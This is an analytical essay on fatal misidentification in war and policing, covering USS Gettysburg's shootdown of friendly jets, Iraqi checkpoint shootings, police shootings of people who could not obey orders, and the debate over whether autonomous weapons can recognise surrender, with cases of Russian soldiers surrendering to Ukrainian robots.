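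Where the fault lies also affects how many people it endangers. A broken transponder, like the one on the Tornado in 2003, endangers only that aircraft, but a fault on the ship can make every friendly aircraft seem not to respond. This probably helps explain why *Gettysburg* targeted three jets in one night. The jets' crews could not have repaired the ship's fault or known that they needed to identify themselves another way.

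The fault extended beyond *Gettysburg*. A Navy officer told reporters in December 2025 that the IFF problem was "across the board" and that the Navy was working to fix the software. Another officer said that correcting defects in Aegis, including some outside IFF, had cost more than $55 million since the shootdown. More than 30 American warships had fought in the region, so other crews may have been relying on the same faulty identification.

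### "Stop shooting at us"

The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a suspected attack on its own side. At 11.25 p.m. GMT, a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what *Gettysburg* had identified as a missile. Then someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that the ship might be firing at friendly aircraft, but for almost five minutes the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire or break off the engagement.

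Most of that delay could not have changed what happened to the two jets, because *Gettysburg* fired both missiles between 11.25 and 11.26. A warning had perhaps a minute to prevent the second launch, and the published accounts don't time the radio call precisely enough to show whether it came before that launch. Still, investigators found that the strike group's admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). No cease-fire order protected the third jet either, and it survived because *Gettysburg* didn't fire.

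The call resembles the officer's remark on *Vincennes* that the aircraft might be commercial. In both cases people received a correct message and treated it as one more piece of information. Somebody in authority, already busy with a battle, still had to believe it and turn it into an order. The Red Sea message was much stronger evidence, because an enemy cruise missile could not have sent a request to stop shooting. It should have been enough to justify holding fire briefly while somebody checked, even at some risk to the ship.

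### Blaming the captain

The investigators found the decision by *Gettysburg*'s captain to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They also criticised sailors at several levels for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The captain left his post in January 2025. The Navy says it took action against those responsible but has not published what it did.

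The captain had a partial excuse because the crew had not properly reported the system failures up the chain of command. If he believed the IFF equipment was working, he had little reason to discount a missing reply. But IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the investigators thought he could have understood the problem and reduced the risk. They also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown.

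Insufficient training also contributed. *Gettysburg* had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had missed the planning for that day's attack. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a short public summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a crew that did not challenge its captain forcefully enough. It doesn't mention IFF or Link 16, although the Navy is fixing the software as well as retraining crews.

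The Navy also judged the two captains by different standards. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had and used. The later investigators judged the second captain's decision against the "totality of information available". On *Vincennes* that information included the correct altitude and the civilian transponder code, so Rogers might well have failed the later standard. The Navy was investigating itself both times, but in 1988 the dead were passengers on an airliner from a hostile country that blamed the United States, which gave American officials more reason to defend their officer.

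### Neither "trust the machine" nor "trust the crew"

On *Vincennes* in 1988, an officer ignored accurate figures from Aegis in favour of his colleagues' reports. The most obvious lesson is to check what people say against the machine's data. A crew that had learned only this would have done no better on *Gettysburg* in 2024, where the data were degraded and people trusted them. The obvious lesson of *Gettysburg* is to doubt the machine, which would not have helped on *Vincennes*.

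It is more useful to ask what the screen would show if the aircraft were friendly. On *Vincennes*, the crew would have expected an airliner to be climbing, which would have prompted someone to check the altitude. They would also have expected it not to answer warnings on the military frequency, so its silence would not have been evidence of a threat. On *Gettysburg*, a friendly jet should have answered IFF, so the crew would have needed to check whether any friendly jet could get an answer through that night. Asking the question takes only seconds, but someone has to be unsure enough to ask it, and both ships were under attack or had been shortly before.

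A person approved the shot on each ship, so neither case involved a machine choosing its own victim. This kind of mistake can also happen without automation. In March 2026 a Kuwaiti fighter pilot reportedly shot down three American F-15E jets over Kuwait. If that account is right, one pilot made at least as many wrong identifications in a single incident as the Patriot batteries made in the whole 2003 war. One false belief about whose aircraft were in the sky could explain all three losses, much as one fault on *Gettysburg* put several aircraft at risk. Automation may still have contributed, because a fighter pilot also depends on radar, IFF and what controllers tell him, and any of these could have misled him.

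## Checkpoints and police orders: people applying the same rule

American soldiers at checkpoints in Iraq killed hundreds of harmless people under a rule much like a sentry gun's. They were looking for suicide bombers, and a car bomb looks like any other car until it explodes. Their standing rules let them fire in self-defence at "hostile intent", defined as the threat of an imminent use of force. Under these rules, "imminent" did not necessarily mean immediate, and there was no limit on how far ahead the danger could lie. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016) criticises this definition as too vague and too broad to guide soldiers under pressure. Soldiers who wanted a more definite test could go by whether the car stopped.

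### Warnings that drivers misread

The Army called its escalation ladder "escalation of force". According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints* (2011), soldiers began with horns, flash-bangs, lights and flares. They also shouted and waved, and some checkpoints had signs. If a car kept coming, soldiers could fire warning shots, then shoot at its tyres and engine, and as a last resort aim at the driver.

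Even a clear sign could mislead drivers. The Christian Science Monitor's *What Iraq's checkpoints are like*, an American reporter's account, describes two-stage checkpoints. Iraqi troops stood beside a sign reading "Stop or you will be shot" in Arabic and English, but usually waved cars through. Drivers then sped up, often without realising that Americans had a second checkpoint several hundred yards further on.

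The soldiers shouted mostly in English. "Most kids can't speak Arabic," Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, the second-ranking American commander in Iraq, said of his soldiers in Stars and Stripes (2006). Human Rights Watch's *Hearts and Minds* (2003) describes soldiers yelling both "Stay in the car!" and "Get out of the car!" with their guns raised. Several of the Monitor reporter's Iraqi drivers took angry shouts to mean "get out of here" and accelerated.

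Hand signals also caused confusion, perhaps more through the raised fist than the raised palm. Infantry use the fist among themselves to call a halt, and a civilian has no reason to know it. A popular story is that Iraqis read an American's raised palm as a greeting, but *How (Not) to Signal “Stop”* (2008), on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, notes that Iraqis also signal "stop" with an open hand.

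Warning shots were probably the most dangerous step short of aimed fire. Kidnappers and assassins worked Iraq's roads, some in Iraqi security force uniforms, and many drivers knew somebody who had survived an attack by speeding away. A driver who heard gunfire and saw armed men might accelerate, which looked to the soldiers like a bomber's final run. Repeating a challenge to a deaf man, as in the sentry gun example, adds little evidence, but a warning shot can be worse because it can make a harmless person behave more like an attacker.

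Shooting at the engine was not reliably safer for passengers than shooting at the driver. In Ramadi in June 2005, Marines fired at the front grille of an Opel that had ignored their hand signals, and then at its driver. Seven of the eleven civilians in the car died, including two children. According to the military's log, the low shots probably passed through the car to the floor, where the family had put the children. At the logged speed of 40 to 45 miles an hour, the car needed only five or six seconds to cover the last 100 metres.

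In September 2008, an elderly man with cataracts was driving a truck in northern Iraq when he met an American convoy. The soldiers shouted, waved and showed their weapons, but he apparently couldn't see them. He understood the warning shots and tried to stop, but his brakes were bad and he lost control of the truck. The soldiers could see only that it was still moving, and they shot him dead.

### The shooting of Nicola Calipari

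On 4 March 2005, shortly before 9 p.m., American soldiers fired on a Toyota heading for Baghdad airport and killed Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer who had just secured the release of a kidnapped journalist, Giuliana Sgrena. Sgrena and the agent driving the car, Andrea Carpani, were wounded.

The soldiers were blocking a slip road so that the American ambassador's convoy could pass safely. According to the Los Angeles Times (2005), they had expected to stay no more than 15 minutes but were still there more than an hour later. The ambassador had reached the airport by 8:10, but twenty minutes later someone told the soldiers that his convoy had yet to pass. They were still guarding the road for him when they fired on Calipari's car.

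The two governments investigated together but could not agree on a common report. Sophie Arie, in *Dueling views of the Sgrena shooting*, compares their accounts:

| Point | American account | Italian account |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 50 mph, the fastest car that evening | Slowing from about 43 mph, for a large puddle and then the junction |
| Warnings | Lights and shouts, then warning shots | Light and gunfire came only seconds apart |
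| Driver's reaction | He heard shots, panicked and sped up | He was in no hurry, and a soldier probably misunderstood his Spanish |
| Soldiers | Briefed daily, with over 1,000 traffic controls behind them | Tense, and to some extent inexperienced |
| Advance notice | Coordination might have prevented the death | Nobody should have to notify the army to pass a roadblock safely |

The disagreement about speed matters less than it seems. The gunners first saw the car about 140 metres away, a distance it would have covered in a little over six seconds at 50 miles an hour and a little over seven at 43. If the American figure is right, the soldiers had about six seconds for all the steps up to shooting, which fits the driver's complaint that the light and the shots came almost together. If the car was going much more slowly, they had more time and less reason to shoot.

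The strongest American evidence is that the soldiers had already turned back 15 to 30 cars with the same light, and none had gone more than a few metres past the line where they first signalled, so most drivers evidently understood. But if all of those drivers were harmless, then counting Carpani, between 3 and 6 per cent of harmless drivers failed the challenge that evening. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Baghdad shooting highlights checkpoint shortcomings* (2005), the American report itself lists several ordinary reasons he could have missed the light, including a phone call, a conversation in the back seat, a wet road and the excitement of the rescue.

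Both governments accepted that there were no warning signs on the approach. The unit's signs were in storage. Human Rights Watch (2005) notes that the Army's written checkpoint procedures called for signs, physical barriers to slow cars, and enough distance for drivers to react. Those procedures did not cover a "blocking position", where soldiers turn cars away without searching them. The unit relied instead on informal habits passed from one unit to the next. American investigators conceded that spotlights and lasers "may not be the best system from a civilian point of view".

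Nobody can now settle the remaining disputes, because the unit's duty logs were destroyed and soldiers moved the car before anyone marked its position, so experts could not work out its speed or stopping distance. CBS News' *Italy Chides U.S. Soldiers* reports that the Italians found no evidence that the killing was deliberate and thought stress, inexperience and fatigue had played a part. American investigators found no negligence by the soldiers and recommended no discipline, according to *Investigation Finds Italian Officer's Death a 'Tragic Accident'* (2005), published by DVIDS, the US military's media service. As with the Tornado in 2003, the soldiers could follow their rules of engagement and still kill someone on their own side.

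### Fewer deaths under the same rules

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 13,963 incidents at checkpoints or involving convoys in leaked American military logs for 2004 to 2009. Most ended harmlessly, but 832 people were reported killed, including 681 civilians and 120 insurgents.

Those figures don't give the share of approaching drivers who were hostile, because they count deaths, and a family car may hold many people. The closest estimate of that share comes from a senior military intelligence source, who told Alastair Macdonald (2006) of Reuters that there had been about 4,000 such incidents in 2005 and that fewer than 2 per cent had involved a real threat. Macdonald could not confirm this. If it is roughly right, soldiers who shot at every car that made them start the ladder would have been wrong about 49 times in 50. The later steps screened out some harmless drivers, but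 civilians still made up about 85 per cent of the civilians and insurgents killed.

In 2006 Chiarelli set out to reduce the shootings. He ordered investigations of all serious casualties, and the Army gave soldiers more training and lasers that could get a driver's attention without a shot. It also worked to explain to Iraqis how to behave at checkpoints. According to the military's figures, soldiers killed seven civilians a week in such incidents in 2005, four a week in January 2006, and one a week by June.

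Chiarelli insisted that he was not changing the rules of engagement. If the figures are right, most of these deaths could have been avoided without changing the rule about hostile intent, by improving the challenge that came before soldiers applied it. Incidents fell much less than deaths, from about 70 a week early in the year to about 50 in one week in June, so soldiers were probably ending confrontations differently as well as having fewer of them.

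But this was not a controlled experiment, and units ordered to shoot fewer civilians also have a motive to underreport shootings. The improvement also seems to have partly faded. The logs record another 320 civilian deaths between May 2006 and the end of 2009, or about 1.7 a week. Tom Gregory writes in *Dangerous feelings* (2019) that, at the worst point, soldiers at checkpoints in Iraq killed or wounded an average of one civilian a day.

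The record in Afghanistan is less clear. Commanders issued tighter directives on the use of force, which the Harvard clinic credits with real reductions in civilian casualties. The United Nations counted 41 deaths in these incidents in 2008, 45 in 2010, 14 in 2012 and 31 in 2013, but these figures vary too much to show the effect of any one order. In 2010 General Stanley McChrystal, then the commander in Afghanistan, said that troops had shot an amazing number of people and that, to his knowledge, none had proved to be a threat.

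### People who cannot give the signal

Clearer signs and better lasers help people who can see, understand and obey them, but police meet many who can't. In Oklahoma City in September 2017, officers investigating a hit-and-run found Magdiel Sanchez, a deaf man, holding a metal pipe outside his home. They ordered him to drop it. Neighbours shouted that he couldn't hear, but as he came closer one officer fired a Taser and another shot him dead. A police spokesman later suggested that officers facing a weapon can get tunnel vision. The neighbours had told the officers what they needed to know, but it made no difference, much like the radio call to stop shooting that reached USS *Gettysburg*.

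Someone who hears the order may not understand it. Sureshbhai Patel had recently come from India to help look after his grandson in Madison, Alabama, when a caller reported a suspicious man walking around the neighbourhood in February 2015. He told the police that he spoke no English. An officer threw him to the ground and left him partly paralysed.

Illness can leave a person unable to respond. In July 2005, days after suicide bombers attacked London, police in Leeds boarded a bus and found Nicholas Gaubert slumped over with a rucksack. He was in a diabetic coma. Because he didn't respond and they feared he might be a bomber, they shot him twice with a Taser. The bombings had raised the officers' estimate of how many silent men with rucksacks were dangerous, but diabetic comas were as common as before. A person having a seizure, or in shock after an accident, could also fail to obey an order.

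Children may need longer to understand an order, and sometimes get almost no time. In Cleveland in November 2014, an officer shot Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old with a replica gun, within two seconds of arriving. The man who called the police had said the gun was probably fake and the person holding it was probably a juvenile, but the dispatcher didn't pass this on.

Michele Colledanchise (2021), in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, cites two further cases to warn robot designers that apparent threats "deceive humans too". In Stockholm in 2018, three officers shot and killed Eric Torell, a 20-year-old with Down's syndrome and autism who was carrying a toy gun. In North Miami in 2016, an officer fired after mistaking a silver toy truck for a gun. Arnaldo Rios Soto, an autistic man, was sitting in the road with the truck. The bullet hit his carer, Charles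 Kinsey, who was lying beside him with his hands in the air, explaining what the object was. Kinsey had signalled his own compliance but couldn't do so for Rios Soto.

*The risks of autonomous weapons*, a 2022 article by Mariana Díaz Figueroa and colleagues in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, examines the danger to people with disabilities. One concern is that a weapon might misread a wheelchair, a prosthesis or an unfamiliar way of moving. Better training data could reduce such errors, because a machine can learn to recognize a wheelchair. But better data would have done little for Sanchez or Gaubert, because deafness and diabetes are usually invisible.

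### Split-second decisions in the laboratory

Psychologists have studied such mistakes with a simple video game. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Joshua Correll and colleagues showed players everyday scenes in which a Black or white man suddenly appeared, holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone or a wallet. The player had to press one button to shoot and another to hold fire.

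The scoring penalised misses more heavily than false alarms. Players gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and lost 40 for sparing one. They gained 5 for sparing an unarmed man and lost 20 for shooting one. A miss therefore left a player 50 points worse off than the right answer, and a false alarm 25 points worse off. By the threshold formula used for the sentry gun, the best strategy was to shoot whenever the chance of a gun was above 25/(25 + 50), or one in three.

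In the first experiment, 40 student players had 850 milliseconds for each decision. They shot armed men faster when the men were Black, and were quicker to decide against shooting unarmed men when the men were white. When the researchers cut the limit to 630 milliseconds for another group, the mistakes also showed bias, with players shooting unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. In a later experiment with adults from the community, Black and white players showed similar levels of bias.

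Later results are mixed. In 2007 Correll and colleagues tested police officers, who showed the same bias in speed but were more accurate than the public. Members of the public needed less evidence to shoot a Black man than a white man, but the officers did not. In 2015 Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin combined 42 studies and found small biases in speed and in readiness to shoot, but no reliable overall difference in how often players shot unarmed Black and white men. A year later, Lois James and colleagues put 80 officers through life-size video scenarios and found the opposite bias. The officers were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones. They may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching. The size and even the direction of racial bias thus seem to depend on who is playing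 and how realistic the test is.

Fear is more relevant at a checkpoint. In 2012 Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues had 36 Dutch police officers decide whether to shoot suspects on a screen, who either drew a gun or surrendered. In some rounds, a device could fire small plastic bullets back at the officers. The officers shot surrendering suspects more often when the device was on. Their eye movements hardly changed, so the researchers concluded that anxious officers looked at the same things but acted more on what they expected to see.

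### Judgement and fear

One reading of this record favours keeping people in charge, because a person can notice when something doesn't fit. Chiarelli wanted his soldiers to count the people in a car, since few if any suicide car bombers carried passengers. The Opel in Ramadi had eleven people in it, in the middle of the afternoon. More than 70 per cent of the incidents in early 2006 happened in daylight, when a gunner would have had a chance of seeing into the car. A soldier doesn't need to be programmed to find a car full of children odd for a suicide attack. Many soldiers presumably did notice such things and held their fire, but their decisions are hard to pick out among the thousands of incidents that ended harmlessly.

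The other reading is that fear often gets in the way of noticing. The soldier who fired on Calipari's car said he was thinking of his young daughters while he counted the seconds. Gregory studied 154 declassified reports of checkpoint shootings in Iraq and argues that soldiers' feelings and racial assumptions shaped what they saw as hostile. According to Peace Science Digest's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints Even More Dangerous for Civilians in Iraq*, the triggers included mundane acts such as driving too fast or swaying into the wrong lane. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots might behave better than soldiers, partly because they don't need to protect themselves, so they can hold fire longer.

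The soldiers' fear was sometimes justified, though. In March 2006 a gunner near Fallujah opened fire on a car heading for a checkpoint, which turned out to be full of explosives. Chiarelli thought that many people would have died if the soldiers had hesitated. A robot in the gunner's place would not have been risking its own life, but waiting could still have endangered any people behind it.

A machine's lack of fear also doesn't help if its designers write the same caution into its rules, as they did with the Patriot's broad criteria for hostile missiles. The advantage Arkin describes exists only if the owners are willing to lose the machine, and they may not be if it is expensive or is the only thing protecting the people behind it.

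## Surrendering to a machine

A soldier who surrenders has a harder task than a driver who has to show at a checkpoint that he was never a threat, because the soldier was one until a moment ago and has to show that he has stopped. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*. Besides prisoners and the badly wounded, this covers a fighter who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". He loses the protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

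The article covers anyone whom the attacker "should" recognise as *hors de combat*, so a soldier can't excuse an attack by saying he overlooked a white flag in plain view. Article 40 forbids fighting under a policy of leaving no survivors. Customary law, which binds states even if they haven't signed a treaty, also forbids attacking someone who has surrendered. All these rules assume that the attacker can tell when someone is surrendering.

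### Why a robot may miss a surrender

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) doubts that robots could reliably recognise surrender. He accepts that they will often be able to tell military targets from civilian ones, but argues that recognising surrender is a further and harder problem. The paper's title comes from the film *RoboCop*, in which a security robot orders a man to drop his gun and shoots him after he has dropped it.

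His first premise is that a machine has to perceive what soldiers are doing, as well as what they are, to spare those who surrender. A machine might find enemy soldiers by looking for a body-sized source of heat within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. But a soldier who has just laid his rifle at his feet and raised his hands still fits that description.

The second premise is that the signs of surrender depend on context. A tank crew typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag. Customs differ between countries, and the two sides in a battle may not share them. Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. The soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's hands, and he intends the enemy to see this. He also intends to make it so plain that missing it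 would be unreasonable. This last intention matters because surrender is rather like a promise, in that giving the sign sincerely, in the right circumstances, changes what other people are permitted to do to him.

The third premise is that some surrenders are fake. Pretending to surrender to gain an advantage is a form of perfidy, which the law of war forbids. If a robot accepted every apparent surrender, soldiers could put their hands up whenever it came near and pick up their rifles once it had gone. After being tricked once, it would need to judge whether the same unit was really surrendering the next time. People often get this wrong too, but Sparrow thinks evolution has made them much better than machines at working out what others intend.

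Most robots also can't take prisoners. Sparrow thinks a soldier who has surrendered to a robot may rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time if there are no troops nearby to collect him. The other side could mistake this for a fake surrender, and armies might come to suspect everyone who surrendered to a machine.

The premise about perception is now the most outdated. In 2015 Sparrow wrote that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognise objects from a moving machine in natural light. Software that tracks people's posture is now common, although smoke, darkness and distance still interfere with it. Fake surrenders are almost as hard to detect as before, because a well-acted one looks the same on camera as a real one.

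Sparrow describes three possible standards for how reliable a robot has to be. It might have to match what soldiers actually do in war, match what we can reasonably expect of a careful soldier, or come close to perfection. People who judge the rules of war by their results should accept the first, because a robot that did even slightly better than soldiers would save lives. Those who think a surrendering soldier has a right not to be attacked should want at least the second. Sparrow doesn't choose between them. The checkpoint shootings in Iraq suggest the first standard could be very low.

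### Permission, limited targets and beacons

One of several solutions Sparrow considers is to have a person approve every attack. If the robot needed approval only in doubtful cases, it would still fire on a surrendering man whenever it confidently mistook him for a fighter. But armies want autonomous weapons largely because they can work when the enemy jams communications and can react faster than people, and requiring approval gives up both advantages.

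A robot could instead attack only soldiers who are firing, since they plainly haven't surrendered. Enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing when it came within range, and they could do so lawfully. Sparrow counts this as a serious loss for a weapon meant to attack. It seems a smaller loss for a guard robot, whose owner may be content if nobody shoots. Weapons described as non-lethal don't solve the problem either, because rubber bullets can kill and a soldier who has surrendered has a right not to be hit by them.

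Another proposal is a surrender beacon, an electronic device that sends an internationally agreed signal. Ships, aircraft and tanks could carry one. Sparrow finds it much harder to imagine every infantryman carrying a beacon, and calls it "wildly implausible" that militias and insurgents could supply them.

The beacon would also have to replace all other ways of surrendering to a robot, because otherwise the robot would still have to recognise raised hands. A soldier who had lost his beacon, or whose battery was flat, then couldn't surrender to a robot at all. The crew of the Tornado shot down in 2003 were in a similar position once their transponder had failed. A soldier could also fake surrender as easily with a beacon as with raised hands, by switching it on, waiting for the robot to leave and switching it off again.

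Sparrow nevertheless thinks it is debatable whether a beacon would be enough. Some attempts to surrender will fail whoever is attacking, so designers whose robots respected an agreed beacon might have done all that could be expected of them. But an army using such robots would know that they might shoot people who were clearly surrendering without using the beacon.

He thinks the most promising approach is to limit autonomous weapons to settings where surrender rarely arises or is easy to recognise. Aircraft in combat have no widely agreed way to surrender, and a submarine's crew can do so only in a few conspicuous ways. This helps little with a robot at a gate, which mostly meets people on foot, whose surrender is hardest to recognise.

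### Short flights and long patrols

Sparrow makes an exception for weapons on what he calls a tight leash, which strike soon after launch at targets a person is already watching. The person can check for signs of surrender before firing, so the weapon doesn't need to. He compares these weapons to a homing torpedo, which may run for as long as 40 minutes. If the target ship surrendered during that time, sinking it would be a tragedy but not a war crime, because it was a lawful target when the crew fired.

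A weapon on a long leash travels or waits for a long time and may choose targets that nobody singled out. Sparrow's example is an unmanned submarine sent to attack all military shipping in a wide area. Whoever launches it can't know which ships will have surrendered by the time it finds them.

How long a weapon acts on its own can matter more than how good its sensors are, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 1 target in 10,000 surrenders while a fast missile is in the air, and that the missile can't recognise surrender at all. In 10,000 launches, it hits one target that has surrendered. Now suppose that an automatic gun guards a front line for months, that 1 in 50 of the soldiers it meets is trying to surrender, and that it recognises nine out of ten of them. For every 10,000 soldiers it meets, 200 are trying to surrender and it shoots 20 of those. The gun recognises surrender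 far better than the missile but hits 20 times as many surrendering targets.

A commander might decide that 20 in 10,000 was an acceptable risk. Sparrow gives two reasons to doubt that judgment. The duty to take precautions may be owed to the particular man in front of the gun, and estimating a risk for soldiers in general weeks earlier is not a way of checking whether he has surrendered. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that will miss surrenders may also come close to ordering that nobody be spared, even if he regrets every such death. Sparrow admits he remains undecided about weapons on a long leash.

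A sentry robot that fires without approval normally stands guard for days or weeks, so it may fire long after the last human decision, and nobody knows in advance who will come. With an operator behind the camera, only a few seconds pass between his decision and the shot.

### Bombs can't accept surrender either

Artillery shells and bombs can't recognise a white flag, yet armies may lawfully use them. Nathan Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, uses this point to defend autonomous weapons. He argues that the law places duties on people, who must direct each attack properly. A weapon that identifies targets poorly is lawful in some places and unlawful in others, and commanders have to know where they may use it.

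Wood also argues that a robot does not have to read minds. Article 41 protects a soldier who "clearly" expresses an intention to surrender, so the soldier is responsible for making it clear. He can lay down his weapon and raise his hands, show a white flag or call out. Wood thinks machines can reliably recognise such signals, and says that some already do. His example, South Korean sentry guns, is weak evidence, because he relies on reports of what the guns could supposedly do.

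This is a good reply to Sparrow's point about intentions. A robot that held fire whenever someone raised empty hands would respect the law without knowing what he was thinking, and anyone who abused its restraint would be the one breaking the law. But a false surrender would harm the owner, who might therefore set the robot to ignore signals it rated as doubtful. It also matters whether a signal has to be clear to a person or to the software. Anyone who saw a man waving a shirt from a cellar window would understand that he was surrendering, even if the software had never encountered a shirt used that way.

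Wood's strongest example is an army that wants to destroy a command centre that usually has five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone. A small autonomous drone would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephones for pistols. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and the army may even have to choose it.

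The example works less well for soldiers. Wood's drone recognises uniforms and weapons, and he expects it to kill every soldier in the building. Unlike the bomb, a drone that moves from room to room gives people time to surrender. A clerk in uniform who heard it coming could put his hands up, but nothing in Wood's description suggests the drone would spare him.

Wood addresses part of this difficulty in a note, where he accepts that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy fighter would be unlawful. Autonomous weapons therefore arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are *hors de combat*, or armies must use them in ways that make this ability unnecessary, such as a single strike that can't hit the wounded again. Wood and Sparrow disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because a single strike is close to Sparrow's tight leash.

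They differ more about weapons that stay and keep shooting. Wood says the law judges people by the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can look and listen, so he has a stricter duty to notice the wounded than a pilot flying past. By that test, a robot with a camera and a microphone a few metres from a man seems closer to the infantryman than to the pilot. The comparison with artillery is weakest for this kind of machine, because an artillery gunner never sees the man's hands.

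Mines are a better comparison for a robot on guard, since they also wait for whoever comes. They can explode long after they are laid, whether or not the victim has surrendered or was ever a fighter. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines under the Ottawa Convention, partly because nobody controls whom they hit. Anti-tank mines can't recognise surrender either, but they remain lawful, so Sparrow doubts that the comparison can settle the argument.

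### Surrenders in Ukraine

Russian soldiers have been surrendering to flying drones since at least 2022, while Ukrainian pilots watch through the cameras. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* describes a Ukrainian programme called "I Want to Live" that let a soldier arrange his surrender by text message, wait for a drone and follow it with his hands in the air. The appointment works much like Sparrow's beacon, because the pilot knows whom to expect, but it doesn't exclude other signals. Some soldiers without an appointment have held written messages up to a drone's camera, which works because a human pilot can read them.

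The first widely reported surrender to ground robots took place in the Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025. Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a fortified Russian shelter with flying drones and with ground robots carrying explosives. In *Inside Ukraine's robot war revolution* (Melkozerova, 2026), Mykola Zinkevych, who commanded the attack, says that one robot blew up the entrance. As a second approached, the Russians held up a cardboard sign to show they were ready to surrender. Flying drones then escorted two soldiers to the nearest Ukrainian position.

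People operated these robots, so a person presumably understood the sign and stopped the second robot from exploding. An autonomous robot sent to destroy the shelter would have needed to find the sign, read it and treat it as a reason to stop. The Russians couldn't have known which kind of robot was coming.

Nearly all the information about the operation comes from the brigade. On 9 July, *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (Hubina, 2025) reported the brigade's first announcement, which described the attack as "without infantry". Zinkevych later said that infantry had waited five kilometres away and then occupied the position without firing a shot. The two statements are compatible if "without infantry" refers only to the assault.

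In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that, for the first time in the war, unmanned machines had taken an enemy position and its occupants had surrendered. According to Melkozerova, he was talking about the 2025 attack on the shelter, so the two announcements describe the same surrender. 404 Media suggested that he might mean an operation north of Kharkiv in December 2025, but Ukrainian soldiers had found only bodies there.

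The best-known video comes from the Pokrovsk area. DevDroid, a Ukrainian manufacturer, released it in January 2026, and it shows three Russian soldiers and the company's Droid TW-7.62, a tracked robot with a machine gun. Kohlmaier (2026), in *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers*, describes them leaving a shelter with their hands raised, walking towards the robot, taking off their equipment and lying down. One was bleeding. Nobody has independently verified the video or established what happened to the men afterwards.

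Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls the capture the first by an autonomous ground combat robot, but also says that the robot works "under remote supervision". Its software can find, lock on to and track targets, but nothing published shows that it recognised the surrender or decided to hold fire. *Russian Soldiers Seen Surrendering to Gun-Wielding Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) points out that a flying drone also seems to have been watching.

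The robot's manufacturer, DevDroid, knows little about what happened. Its head of research, Oleg Fedorishin, said army units don't give the company full details of their operations. He suspected that Ukrainian soldiers had been nearby and that flying drones had helped, according to Antena 3's *„Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre”. Rușii se predau pe capete*, a Romanian report of his interview with Business Insider. He also said other Russians had surrendered to the company's robots, but didn't give enough detail to check the claim.

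Sparrow worried about fake surrenders, but Fedorishin pointed out that they are less dangerous when a robot collects the prisoner. A man who pretends to surrender may attack the soldiers who come to collect him or set off a grenade. If a robot goes instead, the worst he can do is destroy it. Its operator can therefore accept a doubtful surrender that would be too dangerous for a soldier to approach. This advantage disappears if people are close behind the robot.

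Near Huliaipole, the men surrendered when they heard a machine gun nearby, apparently without realising that it was mounted on a robot. Ukrainian soldiers behind the robot then covered them with their weapons and took them prisoner, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot*. The soldiers, rather than the robot, did everything that Sparrow thinks is difficult.

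A much larger surrender followed in the autumn, when Ukraine said it had captured more than 250 Russians in an operation called Vivaldi. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026) report in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* that aircraft dropped robots with heavy guns more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines, and that people controlled them from distant command centres. But the army's video shows human guards around the prisoners, and CNN could not verify it. A Ukrainian officer said the Russians had been surrounded without enough food or water, according to NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026). The Russians probably surrendered more because of hunger than because of the robots.

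These cases hardly test Sparrow's argument, because in each one a person was controlling the machine or standing nearby. They do show that frightened soldiers will try to surrender to a robot and will improvise ways to do it. This could become dangerous, because soldiers who have seen the videos will expect a cardboard sign or raised hands to work, and they can't tell whether a robot has an operator.

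The videos also can't show how often surrender to a machine succeeds, because the army and the manufacturer chose which ones to release, and neither has any reason to publish footage of a drone killing a man with his hands up. The UN Human Rights Office has verified that Russian forces executed 129 Ukrainian prisoners and others *hors de combat* between February 2022 and early 2026. Interfax-Ukraine's *UN confirms occupiers executed 129 Ukrainian POWs since 2022* does not mention drones, so the total doesn't measure drone attacks on people trying to surrender. But the executions do show that human control is a limited safeguard, since an operator who can see that a man has surrendered may still kill him.

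### Banning machines that target people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty that bans both autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict and those that directly target humans. The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the ICRC repeated this call in November 2026.

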